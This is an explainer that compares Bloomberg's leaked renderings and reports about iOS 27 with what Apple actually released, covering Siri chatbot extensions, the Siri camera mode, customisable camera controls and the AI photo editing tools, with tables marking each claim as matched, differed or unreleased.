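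AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) states its conclusion in its headline. The code is good evidence that Apple has worked on the feature, and it supports Gurman's report about tests with Claude. It doesn't show that Apple has an agreement with Anthropic or plans to turn the feature on. A Claude extension also wouldn't necessarily replace Siri fully, because a chatbot can answer a question that Siri passes on without being able to search the user's messages or move a meeting.

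Three later developments could look like the missing feature:

- **iOS 27.2:** Besides new languages, the October update brought suggestions in Messages for quick actions in other apps. The summary quoted by Tsai (2026), in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*, mentions no new chatbot.
- **App actions and skills:** In November, Apple gave developers a preview of tools that let Siri carry out custom actions and tasks with several steps in their apps. They can submit the results to the App Store in spring, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. This lets Siri use other companies' apps, whereas Extensions would let people use another company's chatbot instead of Siri.
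- **A store for agents:** Gurman reported in early December that Apple had discussed an App Store for AI agents, as described by Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*. Downloading an iPhone app could automatically install its companion agent. Apple has only discussed the idea, so it is further from release than the Claude and Gemini links that it had already tested in May.

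iPhone owners can still use Gemini and Claude in their own apps. No published account shows a way to add either to Siri in the public software, and Apple has not given a date for it.

### Real choice or a costly model picker?

Gizmodo welcomed the reported plan because it would give users options while AI companies were trying to lock them in. It also pointed out that Apple stood to benefit, since it takes a share of subscriptions sold through the App Store. If someone subscribed to Claude there to use it with Siri, Apple would earn money from a rival's chatbot.

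The reader who asked about ChatGPT took the opposite view, expecting "a bloated mess" and wanting Apple to "just make Siri good". A harsher version of this complaint is that Apple paid for Google's technology, spent two years rebuilding Siri, and ended up with a costly model picker.

Most of the work on the rebuilt Siri went into things that the menu doesn't offer, such as finding a friend's message or adding a flight to the calendar, so it is unfair to judge Siri by the menu. The complaint about bloat is also weak, because ChatGPT is off by default and the menu stays hidden until the user holds a finger on the text field.

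The released menu offers little choice. It has one outside service, which Siri could already use in 2024, and in the test versions users had to select it again for each conversation. A lasting default would help people who prefer ChatGPT far more than a longer list would. Adding Claude would do little for someone who wants to use it for everything if the menu still returned to Siri each time.

Gizmodo expected OpenAI to be the big loser, because ChatGPT would no longer be the only outside chatbot that works with Apple Intelligence. It still is, but that position is less valuable now that Siri uses ChatGPT only when users ask for it.

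Adding Gemini and Claude to the menu would probably not settle Apple's dispute with the EU. The EU wants rival assistants to have the same access to the phone as Siri, while a chatbot in the menu receives only what the user sends it. A European Commission spokesperson said it was not up to Apple to decide which AI tools people in the EU can use, according to Wccftech's *Apple Stores iCloud Data On Government Servers In China*.

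### What matched, what differed and what is unreleased

| Drawn or reported before the release | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Button with a drop-down menu in Search or Ask | cannot be checked | testers described a press-and-hold menu in the Siri app |
| Choice between Siri and ChatGPT | matched | the Siri app's menu has both |
| ChatGPT stays available as an extension | matched | users turn it on in the Siri settings |
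| Extensions area in Settings | matched | Apple gives instructions only for ChatGPT |
| Internal tests with Gemini and Claude | cannot be checked | hidden code supports the report about Claude |
| Gemini and Claude available through Siri | differed | unreleased as of early December |
| Choice of other services for Writing Tools and Image Playground | differed | unreleased; the settings area is in hidden code |
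| Extensions section in the App Store | cannot be checked | Apple's setup instructions do not mention one |
| Different voices for outside chatbots | cannot be checked | testers did not describe any |

The two "differed" verdicts could change, because Apple can add services in a later iOS 27 update. They count against Bloomberg's earlier reports more than against the 28 May article, in which Gurman wrote only that Apple had tested Gemini and Claude.

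## Siri in the Camera app and the other features drawn

Siri can also answer questions about whatever is in front of the phone. One of Bloomberg's renderings shows a Siri mode in the Camera app, beside Photo and Portrait. Tom's Guide's *Leaked iOS 27 screenshot renders give us our first look* places it on the "bottom mode carousel", the row users swipe to change from photos to video. Other renderings show a panel for choosing camera controls and two photo-editing tools.

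### The long press that few people knew

The Siri mode is a new way to open Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking questions about what the camera or screen shows. On phones with Camera Control, a button on the side, people had to hold it down to open the feature. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Camera App to Get 'Siri' Mode With Nutrition Label Scanning* (2026) suggests that many owners didn't know they could do this.

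Others found Visual Intelligence by accident. It had its own camera screen, separate from the Camera app, according to iDrop News' *Visual Intelligence Finds Its True Home in the iOS 27 Camera App*. People who held the button too long while trying to take a quick photo ended up on that screen, where pressing the button again only captured an image for Visual Intelligence. They had to go back to the Home Screen or put the phone to sleep to get out.

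Gurman's *Apple Plans a Siri Camera Mode and Upgraded Visual AI* (2026) described the plan to move the feature a month before Bloomberg published its renderings, including the Siri camera mode and a redesigned shutter button. Apple's reason, given in the 28 May article, was that it wanted more people to get used to visual AI before it released smart glasses and AirPods with cameras, according to MacRumors' *First Look at AI Camera and Photos Features in iOS 27 Revealed* (2026).

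### What the shutter button does

Apple announced the Siri mode on 8 June, and the first test version included it for people with access to the new Siri. iDrop News found the mode between Photo and Portrait, with a Siri logo on the shutter button.

Tapping the shutter button captures an image, and Siri responds to what it shows. Cult of Mac's *5 ways the Camera in iOS 27 is more refined than ever* describes Siri explaining what an object is, trying to identify a plant's species, and adding the details on a concert poster to the calendar. An Ask button to the left of the shutter is for asking a specific question. A Search button to the right looks for similar images on Google or products in shopping apps.

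Gurman had reported that users could send a photo to an outside AI service. The old Ask button sent questions to ChatGPT, but the new one sends them to Siri. Siri saves these requests in the Siri app, even one-tap lookups such as the meaning of a laundry label.

Holding down Camera Control still opens Visual Intelligence, but now inside the Camera app, so anyone who presses too long can swipe back to Photo. Gurman had reported that the Camera mode would replace the existing Visual Intelligence experience. It did replace the separate screen, but Apple kept the name and the long press.

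It is unclear whether the move has made Visual Intelligence more popular. In November a MacStories writer reported that Apple was testing the same mode for the iPad's Camera app. The writer had trouble remembering to use the feature, but said it worked very well on recognisable products.

### Splitting a bill and judging a meal

To split a restaurant bill, the user photographs it and selects what they ate. They can then send their share through Apple Cash, or work out what everyone owes and request the money, according to MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27*. The feature works only in the United States.

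The nutrition feature is vaguer than early reports suggested. In April, MacRumors expected Siri to scan the nutrition label on a packet and log the figures. Apple instead promised "nutritional insights about a plate of food". On the day of the keynote, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Camera App Gets Siri Mode, Updated UI* (2026) said the feature could help determine the calories in a meal. MacRumors' later guide corrected this, saying that Siri gives no specific calorie count and only assesses whether the food is nutritious and what is good or bad about it.

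One reader of that guide objected that a photograph can't show how much fat or salt a meal contains, or whether the cook added sugar. This is a strong argument against giving exact figures, and may be why Apple avoids them. Siri can still tell a salad from a plate of chips, but this adds little because users can see the difference themselves. Logging the figures from a label would be more useful, but the published accounts don't confirm whether Siri can do that.

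### A designer's prediction

Apple announced on 8 June that it had placed Siri among the camera modes. The designer Mikko Haapoja had predicted on 28 May that Apple would never do this.

Haapoja has a reasonable design argument on his side, because the other modes are for taking pictures or video and Siri mode is for asking questions. In June, one MacRumors reader asked whether Siri mode should be in the Siri app instead, and others wanted to remove it from the row of modes or move it to the end.

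But Apple might put Siri in the Camera app even if it doesn't belong there. Apple had a commercial reason to make visual AI hard to miss, which Bloomberg had reported, and a prediction based on Apple's taste doesn't account for it.

Judging a leak by whether it looks like Apple's work is even less reliable when someone outside Apple drew the picture. A detail can also look normal and be wrong. The paperclip drawn in the Siri app would have seemed typical of Apple, but the released app has a "+" button. If anything, an odd placement is slight evidence that a report is genuine, because someone inventing a feature would probably choose something more conventional.

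A designer's judgement can still help after one failed prediction, such as when an anonymous account posts a screenshot and there is no other evidence. But in this case it had to outweigh a month-old report by a journalist with a strong record.

### The "Add Widgets" panel

Gurman had reported in mid-May that users could choose which controls appear in the Camera app and where. They would pick the controls from "a transparent 'Add Widgets' tray" that slides up from the bottom, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Mac. Each camera mode would have its own set. MacRumors' *Apple Wants You to Build Your Own Camera App in iOS 27* (2026) reports that the default layout would keep the usual buttons, with a separate "advanced" layout for people who wanted more control.

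The 28 May article included a picture of the panel. Cult of Mac's *Detailed iOS 27 renders show Siri’s big makeover* reproduced it beside a second picture of the Camera app and noted that the main screen's controls might be at the top centre.

Apple showed no such panel on 8 June. PhoneArena's *I was excited for the biggest iPhone Camera app upgrade in years* expressed disappointment, and iDrop News called it a "pretty big miss", but added "at least not yet". MacRumors (2026) still saw no sign of the panel in the test version at the end of June.

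The first test version had the top-centre controls shown in the drawings. Apple had moved the flash, Live Photo and Night mode buttons there from the corners, and the full menu button from the top right to the bottom right. AppleInsider found that the menu had also gained settings for depth, file format, a level and a grid. The top-centre position is one of the drawings' better predictions, because the available summaries of the earlier reports mention controls along the top of the screen but not in the centre.

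On 22 June, eWeek's *Apple’s Fall Event Could Bring Three New iOS 27 Features* (2026) summarised Gurman's explanation for the missing panel. Apple's internal versions of iOS 27 had at least part of the feature, and Apple was thought to be saving it for the iPhone 18 Pro launch.

It arrived on 9 September, in the release candidate, the near-final version that Apple gives developers just before a release. MacRumors' *iOS 27 RC Adds Long-Rumored Camera App Controls Customization* (2026) explains how to use it:

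1. Tap the button with six circles at the bottom right of the Camera app.
2. Tap Edit in the top-left corner, which opens a tray called "Add Photo Controls".
3. Add controls to the top of the screen or remove them, then tap Done.

The choices include the timer, exposure, filters, depth, aspect ratio and file format, depending on the phone. Another option restores the default set. One reader hoped to remove the Live Photo button to avoid turning it on by accident.

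The iPhone 18 Pro models have a more advanced version called Pro controls, which adds a histogram (a graph of the picture's brightness levels) and manual settings for shutter speed, white balance and aperture. Apple's press release mentions customisation only for those two models. But MacRumors reported that the simpler tray appeared to be for every iPhone that runs iOS 27, and its readers found it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max and a 16 Pro Max.

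### Is a feature missing if the keynote leaves it out?

Tom's Guide included the Camera controls in its list of seven things that the leaks "got wrong" about the keynote. The list is right that Apple did not announce the controls on 8 June, when Bloomberg had written that Apple planned to announce the features it drew. But it treats a mistake about the date as a mistake about the feature.

Other entries have the same problem. Tom's Guide listed a HomePod with a display among the products that failed to appear, but Apple announced a home display, HomeView, in October. The entry on Siri Extensions has held up better so far, since Gemini and Claude still aren't available through Siri.

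In a keynote, Apple presents only what it wants to promote that day. It has good reasons to hold back a feature that hints at an unannounced phone or would give a later event more to show. Test versions aren't necessarily complete either, because Apple can leave a feature out of the ones it gives developers while its own staff keep using it. Even Apple's full release notes for iOS 27, which iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) published on the day of the release candidate, omit the new Camera tray.

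A feature's absence from a keynote is still some evidence against a leak, because companies do cancel features. Gurman's explanation in June also deserved suspicion, since "it's coming later" can excuse almost any failed leak, but the link to the iPhone 18 Pro launch made it testable. If Apple had released iOS 27 that month without the tray, the report would have been wrong about iOS 27. It is fairest to judge a claim about a version of iOS when that version comes out, so iDrop News' "not yet" was a better verdict in June than Tom's Guide's.

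### Extend and Reframe

Bloomberg described a photo tool called Reframe, which changes a photo's perspective after the user has taken it, and another called Extend, which generates parts of the scene outside the frame, such as the cut-off lower half of a building. Apple (2026) announced both on 8 June, calling Reframe "Spatial Reframing".

In the test version, the user opens a photo for editing, chooses Reframe and drags the image until the angle looks right, according to Tom's Guide's *The 3 new iOS 27 AI tools*. Changing the angle leaves gaps at the edges, which look blurred in the preview. When the user taps Save, an AI model fills them in. Despite Apple's name for it, the tool works with all photos, not just spatial photos, which store depth for the Vision Pro, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools*.

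To use Extend, the user pinches the photo inwards to leave space around it, then taps Extend to fill the space. Extend can also straighten a crooked horizon without cropping anything important. *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* (Hays, 2026) warned in August that it didn't work on every photo.

Both tools run on Private Cloud Compute and work on old photos and on pictures from other companies' cameras, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Bring AI Reframing and Editing Tools to Photos App* (2026). Apple lists them as Apple Intelligence features, separate from Siri AI, so Siri AI's exclusion from European iPhones shouldn't affect them.

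Extend generates whatever it adds, so the lower half of the building may look convincing without matching the real one. In June Apple said that photos edited with these tools would automatically carry SynthID, a hidden watermark that identifies AI edits. By September it was promising SynthID for "most edited images", in an update later in the year.

Gurman had also mentioned a tool for editing photos by describing the change in words, but warned that it might miss the first version of iOS 27. Apple's release notes don't list one for the Photos app, but as with the Camera tray, that doesn't prove it is missing.

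### The grammar checker

Bloomberg may not have drawn the grammar checker. MacRumors listed it among the features Bloomberg had reported earlier, and Cult of Mac and Tom's Guide mentioned it without describing a picture.

The feature arrived as automatic proofreading, which suggests spelling and grammar corrections as the user types. Apple says it works across the system, including in most third-party apps. In two announcements on the same day, Apple described it once as a Siri feature and once as a general Apple Intelligence feature, so it is unclear whether iPhone owners in the European Union have it.

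### What matched and what differed

| Drawn or reported before the keynote | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Siri mode beside Photo and Portrait | matched | it sits between them |
| Redesigned shutter button | matched | it has a Siri logo |
| Google image search in Siri mode | matched | the Search button offers it |
| Sending a photo to an outside AI service from Siri mode | differed | the Ask button goes to Siri |
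| Logging figures from a nutrition label | cannot be checked | published accounts describe general advice about food |
| Panel for choosing Camera controls | matched | Apple calls it "Add Photo Controls" |
| Camera controls at the top centre | matched | in place since the first test version |
| Separate advanced layout, with different controls for each mode | cannot be checked | published accounts describe only the photo controls |
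| Apple announces the Camera panel on 8 June | differed | it first appeared on 9 September |
| Reframe | matched | Apple's full name for it is Spatial Reframing |
| Extend | matched | same name and function |
| Systemwide grammar checker | matched | released as automatic proofreading |
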